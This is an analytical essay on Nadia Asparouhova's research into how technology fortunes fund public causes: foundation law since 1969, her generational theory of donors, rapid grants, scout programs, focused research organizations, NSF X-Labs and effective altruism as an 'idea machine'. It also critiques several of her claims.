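# Nadia Asparouhova on technology fortunes and how they fund science, causes and institutions

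## Who Asparouhova is and why she thinks new fortunes turn to public causes

Nadia Asparouhova, who earlier published as Nadia Eghbal, is an independent researcher who studies how people made rich by technology try to shape public life. She first became known for her work on open source software, which is code that anyone may use free of charge. Her book *Working in Public* is about the people who maintain it, and according to the podcast Idea Machines, she put the book's ideas into practice at the software company GitHub. She also gave Helium microgrants of $1,000 to $5,000 each to 22 people, out of more than 3,500 applications, as she reported in *Seed stage philanthropy*. In the summer of 2021 she left the newsletter company Substack to study philanthropy, she told Sina (2022) in *Nadia Asparouhova on public goods and peer production*. Her essays and interviews from 2022 to 2025 describe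 rich technologists moving away from traditional charitable foundations and towards research institutes, quick grants to individuals, and movements.

Patrons partly fund Asparouhova's own work. Her project page, nadia.xyz, lists a first grant from Emergent Ventures (the economist Tyler Cowen's grant program), unnamed later sponsors, and a 2024 seminar that Cosmos Ventures paid for. Schmidt Futures, founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, supported her research for *Early stage funding markets for science*. In *Idea machines*, published in May 2022, she praised the infrastructure of Schmidt Futures and listed it, along with a movement Cowen co-founded, among her emerging "idea machines", networks that turn an ideology into projects. Schmidt Futures was backing her work that summer. She discloses all this, and nothing suggests that a sponsor changed a conclusion, but she sees patronage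 largely from the recipient's side.

### Two definitions of philanthropy

Asparouhova told Sina that philanthropy is "risk capital for public goods". This is her preferred definition, and it borrows from venture capital, which funds young companies that will mostly fail. Economists reserve "public good" for things that are hard to charge for and that one person can use without leaving less for others, but she uses it more loosely, for schools and roads as well as malaria nets. She says donors should first ask whether a problem concerns public or private goods, and only then choose between a company and a charity. They should also ask who will take over when the money stops, she adds, since a successful experiment usually becomes a business or a government program.

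She was blunter in December 2022, when she told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Nadia Asparouhova — Tech elites, democracy, open source, & philanthropy*, "I don't really think philanthropy is about altruism." She is interested in why people who have made a lot of money start to think about their place in society, and she explained this largely as a way to keep power by gaining influence over media, universities and government. She did not mean this as an accusation, and told Patel she is not "wealth critical" at all.

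The two definitions are compatible, because the first is about what the money does and the second is about why people spend it. A donor who wants to protect his position can still pay for a good library. But if the second definition is right, a donor's sincerity is poor evidence that the public benefits.

### The foundation and its rivals

For most of the twentieth century, a rich American who wanted to act on this scale set up a private foundation. This is a tax-exempt body, usually endowed by one donor or family, that makes grants under legal rules on spending, reporting and political activity. A foundation can last forever, but by Asparouhova's account John D. Rockefeller proposed a federal charter that would have limited his to 50 or 100 years. The charter failed, and foundations organized under state law instead, with no such limit.

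Congress investigated foundations repeatedly after the Second World War. Asparouhova stresses the fear that they were steering public opinion, and cites the lawyer Rene Wormser, who called foundations a "cartel". Fishman (2020) puts more emphasis on tax in *The Private Foundation Rules at Fifty*. Wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of untaxed assets, and from 1961 the Texas congressman Wright Patman publicized cases of financial misconduct. A 1965 Treasury study of 1,300 foundations was favorable to the sector but found serious abuses among a minority. Congress held hearings in 1969, just after the Ford Foundation had given $131,000 to eight former aides of the assassinated Robert Kennedy. A Brooklyn congressman testified that his challenger had courted voters with grants from a family foundation.

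The Tax Reform Act of 1969 penalized foundations for lobbying and electioneering, put conditions on grants to individuals, and set a minimum annual payout. A Senate committee also added a forty-year limit on tax exemption, similar to Rockefeller's old idea, but the full Senate rejected the limit.

Asparouhova says the 1969 Act set the minimum payout at 5% of the endowment, but that is today's figure. According to Steuerle (1976), in the Treasury paper *Distribution Requirements for Foundations*, the House voted for 5%. Senator Percy then won an amendment for 6%, adjusted every year to market yields, which became law. A foundation whose income exceeded this amount had to pay out the income. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015) show that Congress set a fixed rate in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981, though they list the 1970 rate as 7% rather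 than 6%. Arcot (2026) makes the same mistake as Asparouhova in *Philanthropy's best kept secret*, saying that the rate was set at 5% in 1969 and has not changed since.

The correction slightly strengthens her argument, since the original rule was harsher than the one she describes. Nearly 5,000 grantmaking foundations, about 15% of the total, had closed by 1974, according to *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*, a paper from the donors' advocacy group Philanthropy Roundtable. But foundation giving has roughly quadrupled in real terms over 25 years and passed $105 billion in 2022, according to the same paper. So foundations survived the Act, and whatever technologists are doing instead comes on top of a large and growing sector.

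Asparouhova also complains that foundations drift from their donors' intentions. She told Patel that Henry Ford put company stock into the Ford Foundation for tax reasons, and that control passed to a board he would never have chosen. His grandson eventually resigned from the board in frustration. Asparouhova says she has no quarrel with the foundation's views, and it funded her research in 2016. But it had to treat her as a contractor, outside its grant budget, because Congress had restricted grants to individuals in response to those payments to Kennedy's aides. She concludes that foundations cannot fund individuals directly. That goes too far, since Fishman describes conditions for these grants, such as a specific objective or a report, and not a ban.

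Technology donors found two ways around all this. The first is the philanthropic LLC, an ordinary company used for giving. Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective was perhaps the first, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative followed. An LLC can invest in businesses and pay for advocacy as well as fund charities, but it does not get a foundation's tax exemption. The second is the donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and recommends grants later, sometimes much later. Asparouhova calls it a "hacky workaround". Foundations can use it too, since, as Philanthropy Roundtable acknowledges, a grant to such a fund counts towards the foundation's required 5% payout.

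### Generations of wealth

The legal history explains how donors give, but not which causes they choose. Asparouhova's main claim is that donors choose causes in cohorts. She argues that people who grew rich in the same boom did so by betting on something that looked wrong at the time, and came to share a view of how change happens. They apply that view again when they turn to public causes.

Her first cohort made its money in finance and the early technology industry, and she nicknames it after Davos, the Swiss resort where political and business leaders meet. Its members like measurement and global institutions, and they look for the best opportunities anywhere in the world, which is how she explains the Gates Foundation's interest in global health. The startup founders of the 2010s had watched students with no experience disrupt whole industries. They back exceptional individuals against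 institutions, campaign to bring talent to America, and pay well for it. She cites Jeff Bezos's support for Altos, a research institute that hired scientists away from universities on very high salaries. People who made money in crypto (digital currencies and other systems that run on shared software rules) worry more about any one person gaining too much power. They prefer to hand out tools and protocols so that many groups can run their own experiments. In 2022 she thought it was too early to say what this last cohort would leave behind.

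Asparouhova assigns some donors to a cohort based on their beliefs and public conduct rather than how they made their money. Bill Gates made his fortune in software, but she groups him with the financiers. She groups Bezos with the startup founders because of how he behaves now, although he came to Amazon from a hedge fund, as Patel pointed out. She put Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange had collapsed a month before the interview, "squarely in the finance crowd" because he followed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which giving does the most good. However, her theory needs the source of the money to predict the giving. If a donor's style decides the cohort, no donor's giving could count against the theory.

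She could correct this by defining each cohort in advance, by date and industry. The new AI fortunes would be a fair test. In *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, Kling (2026) quotes an estimate of about $37 billion a year in intended giving, and if that is even roughly right, the test would also be a large one.

### What pushes the rich into public life

Many rich people never try to change society, so Asparouhova's theory also includes two triggers for those who do. The first is a threat to the group's power. She told Patel that technologists were content to build companies until the press and public turned against them in the mid-2010s and they had to defend their position. The second is a technological paradigm shift, an idea she takes from the scholar Carlota Perez. Perez describes a cycle in which a new technology brings a frenzy of investment, then a crash and a backlash, and then a period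 of institution building.

The timing gives her argument mixed support. She returned to it in 2025 in "Rewriting the Californian Ideology," published in *American Affairs*, using two cases from the Gilded Age. Rockefeller's fits well, since the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and the Rockefeller Foundation followed a couple of years later. Andrew Carnegie's fits less well, because he published his essay "Wealth" in 1889, three years before the Homestead Strike, her example of public anger erupting. In the startup generation, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are also an awkward fit. They became major funders of effective altruism in the early 2010s, before most of the backlash, and in a style she associates with finance. She argues in the 2025 essay that early technology donors were unsure of their own worldview and copied the Davos one. That may be true, but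 a theory that allows a generation to borrow its predecessor's habits until it finds its own can fit almost any example.

Patel pointed out that the deregulation of energy markets in the 1980s and 1990s made billionaires in Texas but, as far as he knew, led to no philanthropic movement. Asparouhova agreed, and replied that being wealthy is not the same as being elite. She said the Texas energy billionaires do give, but locally. She compared them to the Koch family, in which the father made the fortune and ran a local family foundation, and only his sons set out to influence national debate.

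This distinction is sensible, but the Koch story gives little support to her two triggers. She named no threat or new technology that moved the sons. She said the change was in "intention", which is what the theory was supposed to explain. The paradigm-shift condition has a similar weakness. Following Perez, she says some technologies are not paradigm shifts, so when a boom produces no public movement, one can always say afterwards that it was the wrong kind of boom. The backlash trigger is better because an observer can date a backlash and then check whether the giving changed.

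### Who gave them the right?

If she is right, a small group is using private money to settle public questions, partly in self-defense. Members of Congress raised the tax side of this problem in 1969, when Patman said the Mellon family could study medieval tombstones all it liked, but not with tax-free dollars. That objection doesn't apply to an LLC that spends taxed money, but the objection to private power over public questions still does. The Carnegie-funded Flexner Report of 1910 was meant to raise the standard of American medical schools. It did, but the reforms, which no one had voted on, also closed most of the schools that trained Black doctors. Arcot argues that in giving today, too, the communities that depend on a decision have no part in making it.

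Asparouhova argues for pluralism in philanthropy, which she regards as a form of free expression. Citizens can try things without asking the government's permission, and the government may later adopt what works. In *Idea machines* she responds to the fear that everyone becomes "an e-serf of a billionaire with an agenda" by arguing that the solution is more billionaires with more agendas. A person with an idea can then shop around among many funders instead of having to beg a couple of them.

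This is a good answer for people with ideas, but it does much less for the people the ideas are tried on, who get no more say with forty funders than with two. Voters get a say when government adopts an idea, but often after the experiment has changed the situation, as it had with the medical schools. Asparouhova also doubts that wide participation works. She told Patel that most participation in open source turns out to be noise, and that one person or a handful do the work. That may well be true of software, where someone who dislikes how a project is run can copy the code and leave, but patients and pupils usually don't have that option.

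### From fighting institutions to running them

In 2022 Asparouhova described people made rich by startups as hostile to institutions, and wondered whether such a group could have lasting influence. By 2025 she described them differently. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* takes its title from a 1990s essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who portrayed Silicon Valley as libertarian. Asparouhova argues that people in technology are now more "Hamiltonian", after Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong national government. They want to build state capacity, the government's ability to get things done. She points to new think tanks in Washington, campaigns in San Francisco's local elections, and a former venture capitalist, JD Vance, as vice president.

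She also draws on a 2017 survey by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra, in which 24% of technology elites wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The survey predates most of the changes she describes, so it supports the narrower claim that technologists were never very libertarian and have mainly changed their methods.

The essay also qualifies her theory of generations, because the startup cohort no longer has one program. She counts at least seven subcultures, from effective altruism to the New Right, and thinks that dozens of billionaires with money behind their ideas have left a "vacuum of elite leadership". The cohort's members still share a dislike of stagnation and a faith in talented individuals, but these beliefs are much narrower than the worldview she described in 2022 and less useful for predicting where the money will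 go.

Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, sees continuity instead. To him, the technology executives standing behind Donald Trump at the 2025 inauguration recall Newt Gingrich's appearance on the cover of *Wired* thirty years before. Asparouhova's own evidence is mixed. One of her leading examples is the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's effort to shrink the federal government, which shows technologists engaging with the state but is an odd example of them building it up. She concedes that the turn could end in nihilism and that the people in the White House are only one faction. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, fits her thesis much better because it has worked with the National Science Foundation to test new ways of choosing and funding research.

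## How technologists fund science: companies, private institutes and new kinds of grant

Private donors had been trying new ways to fund research for years before the Institute for Progress took such ideas to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Asparouhova's *Understanding science funding in tech, 2011-2021*, published in March 2022, traces how technology donors' methods changed over that decade. It draws on public announcements and interviews with people in the field. Asparouhova warns that she has no scientific background and that nobody can say exactly why a culture changed.

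The complaints about science stayed much the same throughout, but donors' ideas about how to fix the problems changed. Scientists wait many months for grants, and reviewers prefer safe proposals to risky ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, gives most of its grant money to older scientists.

### From companies to institutes

From 2011 to 2014, technologists who wanted faster scientific progress mostly started companies or invested in them. Tyler Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* partly blamed America's slow growth on a shortage of scientific breakthroughs. Cowen dedicated the book to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm adopted the slogan "We were promised flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Even Thiel's grant program, Breakout Labs, drew income from its grantees' royalties and intellectual property.

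By 2015 some founders were rich enough to try philanthropy and had noticed that companies are poorly suited to some research. Sam Altman, then president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, gave $10 million to start YC Research, a nonprofit lab for work that takes a very long time or technology that he thought no single company should own. The same year, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Its first commitment was $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease, including $600 million for Biohub, a research center in San Francisco. Altman, Elon Musk and others also pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and stressed open publishing and open patents. OpenAI, which Altman had helped to found, later took on a for-profit structure despite his concern about ownership.

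Asparouhova noticed that each of these efforts centered on its own donor. In 2018, donors began to coordinate. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *The Atlantic* that science was producing less for the money spent on it. A later essay by Collison and Cowen started a community called progress studies, and in 2021 funders and founders met at a workshop on bottlenecks in research. New organizations appeared around this time, including New Science, which offers fellowships to young life scientists, and the Arc Institute, a biomedical lab in Palo Alto.

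Arc is a good example of the new cooperation. More than a dozen donors pledged over $650 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). They included Collison and his brother John, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Arc's scientists get renewable eight-year funding that is not tied to any project, and can keep their university posts. The donor list fits poorly with a strict version of Asparouhova's generations of wealth, since people from different booms backed the same institute. Collison is married to one of Arc's leaders, Silvana Konermann, and had already founded a grant program with the other, Patrick Hsu.

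Asparouhova credits the burst of activity partly to the pandemic, which made people impatient with slow institutions and readier to act. Essays and workshops had also made it respectable to found something other than a startup. The crypto boom of 2017 created new donors, and she thinks it also made other ambitions look modest, so that starting a nonprofit lab no longer seemed strange next to trying to rebuild society from the ground up. She admits this last effect is hard to prove.

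All of this happened within about four years, so her interviews cannot separate the causes. But the scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques had spent years thinking about a new type of research organization before anyone paid for one. This is some evidence that the pandemic and the new money explain the timing better than they explain the ideas.

### The $100B problem

People in the field talk about "the $100B problem", a phrase that Asparouhova credits to David Lang, who runs the Experiment Foundation, a science funder. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on research and development, while she put the whole recent wave of private initiatives at perhaps several billion dollars. Donors cannot replace government funding on that scale. Most of the people she interviewed hoped to show federal agencies what works and let them copy it.

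In her January 2023 report, *Early stage funding markets for science*, Asparouhova says the Rockefeller Foundation pioneered the fixed-term project grant for medical research in the 1930s, and so prepared American scientists for the NIH's way of working. This is a precedent for technologists who fund new kinds of grant, though a slightly embarrassing one, because they now complain about fixed-term project grants.

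The ratio also understates the overall role of private donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the federal share of funding for basic research at universities and nonprofit institutes fell from 56% in 2010 to 50% in 2020, when nonprofits and philanthropists contributed $9.8 billion. But much of this money goes to fields the government already funds. A 2013 study by Fiona Murray, which Asparouhova cites, found that science donors mostly add to fields that already have funding and rarely look for gaps. A few billion dollars spent on those gaps could therefore matter more than the ratio suggests.

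Some crypto enthusiasts don't want to rely on persuading government. They want new systems of ownership and reward that let scientists earn money directly by producing public goods. VitaDAO, an online collective, funds research on aging and usually takes ownership of the resulting intellectual property, which in theory raises the value of its digital token. It had put $1.5 million into two projects by January 2022. One person told Asparouhova that crypto networks could rival federal funding within a decade.

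Meanwhile, crypto donors were putting far more money into conventional organizations. Jed McCaleb's Astera Institute joined a $70 million project on aging in mice, and Buterin backed Arc. Asparouhova thought the crypto route was much more likely to fail than the conventional one, but would achieve far more if it worked. A token tied to patents also gives its holders a reason to prefer research they can sell, which is the same problem that led donors to move from startups to institutes.

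### Rapid grants and the search for a champion

Asparouhova's 2023 report is about funding for research at its earliest stage, before a federal agency would normally consider it. One method is the rapid grant, which has a short application and a decision within weeks or a few months.

Cowen, Collison and Hsu opened the best-known program, Fast Grants, in April 2020, ten days after having the idea, because scientists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend existing federal grants on Covid. Applicants needed a university post and a project that could help within six months. The form took less than half an hour, according to a news story that plawiuk (2021) reposted, and four part-time staff and 20 outside reviewers sent out the first grants within 48 hours. The program received 4,000 applications and made 260 grants of $10,000 to $500,000, worth $50 million in all. Asparouhova dates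 the whole $50 million to 2020, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy says the founders raised it over a year and a half and finished spending it by January 2022.

The money came quickly, but only about 6.5% of applicants received it, compared with around 20% for NIH research grants. The short form saved every applicant time. Filling in 4,000 half-hour forms takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. One scientist told Asparouhova that a conventional application takes at least a month of full-time work, and at that rate 4,000 applications would take more than 300 years of work.

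Rapid grant programs often look for one champion, a reviewer who strongly wants the project to happen, rather than the consensus a conventional panel looks for. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of five, giving one 5, 2 and 2 and the other 4, 3 and 3. The second has the higher average, but a program looking for a champion would favor the first. Impetus Grants, which funds research on aging, tends to fund a project if a single reviewer is strongly in favor. The blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants backed a plan to automate the testing of cell culture media, the mixtures in which labs grow cells, after several biologists said they would love it themselves but weren't sure anyone else would use it.

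Because a champion rule requires only one person's support, it also allows more mistakes and favoritism. Asparouhova answers that champions stake their reputations, and administrators will listen less to someone who makes several bad bets in a row. But the same funders expect most of their projects to fail and may wait decades for a success, so it is hard to see how they would spot a bad champion in time.

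The main evidence for Fast Grants is a survey by its own founders. Cowen reported in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) that 64% of responding recipients said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. The survey covered 81 recipients, who had reason to speak well of their funder, and had no comparison group. The founders could have asked the rejected applicants too. If most of them did their projects anyway, the 64% is probably too high. Impetus Grants, which funds a different field, made a much lower guess about its own first projects, estimating that only about 27% would have failed to find traditional funding.

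Fast Grants paid for useful work, including a saliva test from Yale that won emergency approval in August 2020. Some infectious disease specialists doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites a *Washington Post* article from that October. Others pointed out that the NSF had made quick grants without outside review since 1990. That program grew from $11.5 million in 2019 to $120.1 million in 2020, more than twice what Fast Grants ever spent. Still, the number of applications from top universities surprised the Fast Grants founders, which suggests that federal money was not reaching everyone fast enough. Cowen limited the lesson to "times of emergency", according to Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*.

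Both grantees and administrators told Asparouhova that the grants' biggest limitation was their small size. A few hundred thousand dollars pays one scientist for a year or two, and some recipients had to start looking for their next grant almost as soon as they got the first. She compares this to startups in the early 2010s, when the number that raised a first "seed" round grew 5.5 times but the number that raised the next round grew only 1.4 times.

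### Scouts

A scout program gives chosen individuals a budget and largely follows their recommendations. Venture capital firms did this first. In the programs Asparouhova studied, a scout typically had between $50,000 and $300,000, often to spend within a year. Scouts usually recommend grants without handling the money themselves. The organization can refuse a recommendation but tries to do so rarely, because scouts have little reason to take part if their choices need constant approval.

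The Future Fund ran the most ambitious version. Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund until his exchange, FTX, collapsed. The program began in early 2022 as a six-month trial, alongside an open call for applications, and covered artificial intelligence and biosecurity among other areas. The fund called its scouts regrantors and paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants. It also topped up the budgets of some who had spent all their money on good grants. More than half of the regrantors made no grants in the first three months.

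In an update that June, the staff said most of these grants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. They also said the open call took a lot of their time, and that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour. These claims concern convenience and discovery, and the fund made them far too early to know whether the projects had worked. Paying scouts by volume also creates a questionable incentive when the money belongs to someone else.

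A few people worried that scouts would fund their friends. Asparouhova replies that anyone who gives out money faces this temptation, and that scouts have reputations to protect. She also suggests publishing the grants. That would help, but she underestimates the problem. Scouts are valuable because they know people the funder doesn't, which also makes it hard for the funder to tell whether a scout chose someone for their talent or as a favor.

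The informatics professor Johan Bollen and his colleagues proposed a more democratic system in 2014. Every scientist would receive an equal sum and have to give a fixed percentage of it to other scientists, so nobody would need to pick the scouts. Government agencies have been unwilling to try it. The Dutch parliament called for a pilot in 2016, but the country's main science funder had not run one when Asparouhova wrote her report.

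Small scout programs have at least been cheap to run. Lang wrote for the Good Science Project in 2024 that his program had made about 250 grants in three years, most of them under $10,000, with a few dozen scouts and himself as the only employee, working half-time.

### Focused research organizations

Marblestone wanted a fast, cheap way to map the brain. The work needed engineers as well as neuroscientists, and would produce a tool for others but few papers for its builders. University careers depend on papers, and no company could expect to profit soon enough. In 2020, he and Rodriques proposed tackling problems like this with a focused research organization (FRO), a team with one technical goal and a fixed lifetime.

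Asparouhova says a focused research organization (FRO) typically costs $25 million to $75 million over five to ten years. Funders choose a project by asking whether the goal is definite, whether researchers in the field need it, and whether a company or a university lab could do it instead. The uncertainty should be about speed, cost and use, not about whether the goal is possible. Her example of a suitable project is sequencing the human genome. She also points out that nobody has clearly arranged to maintain an FRO's tools after it closes, and that winning users can take longer than the FRO's lifespan.

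Schmidt Futures, which supported her report, also funded two of the first three FROs, but her description has held up well. Convergent Research, the nonprofit that Marblestone runs, has spent almost $400 million on a dozen FROs, or about $33 million each, according to *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding*, a 2026 IEEE Spectrum article. In a December 2025 FAS interview, *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone said FROs had produced the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets in the body, a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of protein analysis, and software that helped start an industry in AI for mathematics. A few FROs had become new nonprofits, and he expected the first major commercial spinouts soon.

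These results are easier to check than a rapid grant program's, because anyone can confirm whether a dataset exists. But they come from the people who invented and run the model, and they don't show what a university would have done with $33 million. Rodriques called the model "still an experiment". He has also loosened its five-year rule, saying that founders should fit the timetable to the mission.

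### Washington copies the idea and cuts the budget

In 2022, nobody Asparouhova interviewed could explain how private experiments would change federal agencies. Much of that influence has since come through think tanks. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress proposed 20 independent "X-Labs" in rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, and in May 2026 the NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for an X-Labs program. Selected teams get $1.5 million in the first year and can then win up to $50 million over the next two or three years if they meet milestones and are substantially independent of universities.

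The strategy of demonstration worked at least once, but before anyone had good evidence of which ways of funding science work best. A supporter of the program told IEEE Spectrum that "we don't have great evidence comparing how different funding mechanisms perform". Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, had warned The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that efforts to improve science usually rest on good intentions without evidence of whether they worked, though he welcomed the donors' willingness to experiment. Stuart Buck, whose reform group the Collison brothers fund, replied in effect that the evidence may take decades.

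The sociologist David Peterson told the same reporter that some scientists think technologists see science as another taxi industry to disrupt, and know little about how different fields work. The historian Eric John Abrahamson compared them to Carnegie and Rockefeller, who also wanted to remake scientific institutions. In a 2026 essay in *Science* that Pacheco-Torgal (2026) summarizes, the economist Pierre Azoulay accepts that grants are bureaucratic and waste scientists' time. But he argues that an institute with a block of money develops its own hierarchy and patronage, whereas grants let scientists move between employers, seek money from several places and train students.

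Daniel Correa, who leads the Federation of American Scientists and championed FROs early on, answers Azoulay in the federation's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. He says X-Labs take only about 2% of the NSF's budget, so they add variety without replacing grants. He also cites Azoulay's own research, which found that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced more novel work by funding people instead of projects. That finding supports long, flexible funding such as Arc's eight-year terms, but it is weaker support for leaving the university altogether, because Hughes investigators generally stay at theirs.

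The NSF's budget is a harder problem. *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the White House wants to cut the agency's budget by 55% in 2027. The agency has canceled or suspended about 1,400 grants since early 2025, and its new research awards fell from 11,000 to about 8,800 in a year. Congress largely rejected similar cuts for 2026, and a House subcommittee has proposed a 20% cut for 2027. But a 55% cut would remove about $4.8 billion a year, roughly what Asparouhova thought the entire wave of private science funding was worth in total.

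Correa insists that X-Labs use their own directorate's money and take nothing from ordinary grants. But Watney originally proposed paying for them by reallocating existing science budgets, and the source of the money matters less if the whole agency shrinks. The administration has also adopted much of the donors' diagnosis. In the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), it complains of slowing productivity, dependence on "legacy institutions" and incentives that reward conformity. An official who accepts that diagnosis can use it to justify creating new kinds of lab or spending less on the old ones.

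The cuts most weaken the case for rapid grants and scouts, because a small early grant is only useful if someone, usually the NIH or the NSF, pays for the next stage. A finished FRO leaves behind a tool that people can use even in a bad budget year, although somebody still has to maintain it. Lang has changed his mind about the strategy. In *The Shape of Science to Come*, he says he "fixated on the wrong outcome", and he now thinks that science also advances when more people can take part in it. Donors can also try to persuade a different government. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has paid Convergent to train founders there, and Marblestone expected one or two new British FROs in 2026.

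## How funders and communities build movements

For years, people who wanted to reform science had a community and plenty of ideas but hardly any money. According to Asparouhova, their cause moved much faster once Schmidt Futures and the progress studies community took it up. She gives this example in *Idea machines*, her essay about what a good idea needs to have any effect. She defines an idea machine as a network of thinkers, operators and funders, built around an ideology, that turns ideas into outcomes. Her main example is effective altruism (EA). She admires how it is organized but doesn't share its beliefs.

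### How effective altruism got its parts

An idea machine begins with an ideology that draws people together. EA's ideology came from utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they improve everyone's wellbeing, and from rationalism, an online movement for clearer thinking. The EA community formed around Oxford University and the website LessWrong. Without a shared ideology, even very large donations don't grow into a network. Asparouhova gives the example of Marc Benioff, the founder of the software company Salesforce, whose giving she thinks reflects the progressive views of a closed circle of peers.

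The community then needs an agenda for putting the ideology into practice. Without one, Asparouhova says, it is only a group of like-minded people. Effective altruists developed their agenda, a list of priority causes, largely at conferences and on an online forum. A community also needs a funder to carry out its agenda. Asparouhova told Patel that without funding, its members are "just sitting around and talking".

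Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna became EA's major funders. In December 2010 the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and the next year they founded Good Ventures. Tuna learned about the charity evaluator GiveWell from *The Life You Can Save*, by the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. In *Our Story*, the couple recall that most people told them to focus on their passions, advice that "didn't get us very far". Then Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability, and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. They wondered how many other problems were like this. The press profile *Facebook Fortune* describes how they began paying GiveWell to build what became Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. With its help, Good Ventures has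 given away more than $5 billion.

This doesn't quite follow Asparouhova's order, in which a community writes an agenda and a funder then pays for it. Moskovitz and Tuna started with money and no fixed cause, and paid for the research used to choose many of the causes. EA has also reached some donors before they were rich. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote a guest post about his own donation for GiveWell's blog in 2010. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

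Once there is money, operators run the projects and "scene builders" recruit people and keep the community going. Support organizations maintain the community's values and working habits. In EA these include 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. Asparouhova thinks EA is unusually good at this stage because it offers newcomers many ways to take part, from donating some of their salary to starting an organization. Critics often complain that EA attracts too few operators, and without them a network would have nobody to carry out the plans it has funded.

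The last part is outcomes. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving estimates that its grants to proven health programs have saved over 100,000 lives. It also supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine that several countries are now giving to children.

Asparouhova calls an idea machine "self-sustaining", which is too strong even for EA. Coefficient is the largest single funder of EA's "meta" charities, which recruit people or raise money for other charities, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). Its budget for careers and effective giving rose from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes how the movement's money increasingly ends up with other effective altruists. Any network built on Asparouhova's plan has to spend some of its money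 on itself, but her plan sets no limit on how much.

She separates idea machines from three things that resemble them. A movement such as YIMBYism ("yes in my backyard", the campaign to build more housing) pursues one specific result and has no reason to continue once it succeeds. A paradigm shift is a change in attitudes too broad for anyone to direct, and she counts web3, the attempt to rebuild the internet on crypto, as one. One donor's personal giving doesn't qualify either. In 2022 she thought neither Jeff Bezos nor Elon Musk had an idea machine, despite their money and admirers.

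### Three diagnoses, four years later

Asparouhova used her list of parts to identify what several younger networks lacked. Progress studies, Collison and Cowen's community, had a philosophy and its first support organizations, but no agenda. She named one exception, the Institute for Progress, which was already running projects.

One of the community's organizers had told Asparouhova that a top-down agenda might constrain creativity, but came to think an agenda would help if it inspired people without binding them. Others argued about how specific it could be. One wanted enough detail to get results but not so much that people would quarrel. Another replied that quarrels were unavoidable because progress depends on contested policies, such as housing rules and nuclear regulation.

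By 2025 progress studies had an agenda and much more money. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) promised at least $120 million over three years for work on housing and innovation, and possibly energy and clinical trials. Some of this was for expanding progress studies and the related "abundance" movement, which wants government to remove barriers to building. The Roots of Progress Institute, which began as one man's blog, held its second annual conference that year, with OpenAI's Sam Altman and the White House science director among the speakers. It had also trained 74 writing fellows, one of whom helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

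Asparouhova was right about what the community lacked. But a large funder supplied much of the agenda, as Moskovitz and Tuna had done for effective altruism. That funder had also been a founding donor to the Institute for Progress.

Schmidt Futures had the opposite problem. It had an agenda and money, but spent little time on a philosophy or a community. Its core science work has since moved to a new charity, Schmidt Sciences, which covers fields such as astrophysics, climate and AI. The charity is still active, and its *News and Updates* lists $26 million in climate grants in August 2026. The work continued without a community, though the result looks more like an ordinary science funder than a new kind of network. A reader in the progress community had asked how a single organization could be an idea machine, which is a fair question because Asparouhova defines an idea machine as a network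 built around an ideology.

Her third case was It's Time to Build, named after a 2020 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It had an ideology and money, though as far as she could see, all the money went to startups. It lacked a clear agenda, a recognizable community and support organizations. She thought this would limit its long-term cultural impact. She could name only a couple of possible scene builders, the talk show Good Time Show and Andreessen's online magazine, Future. Future soon closed, but Sriram Krishnan, the show's co-host, became a White House adviser on AI. Andreessen's circle gained political influence without most of the parts on her list. Cultural impact is harder to measure, and her prediction could still prove right.

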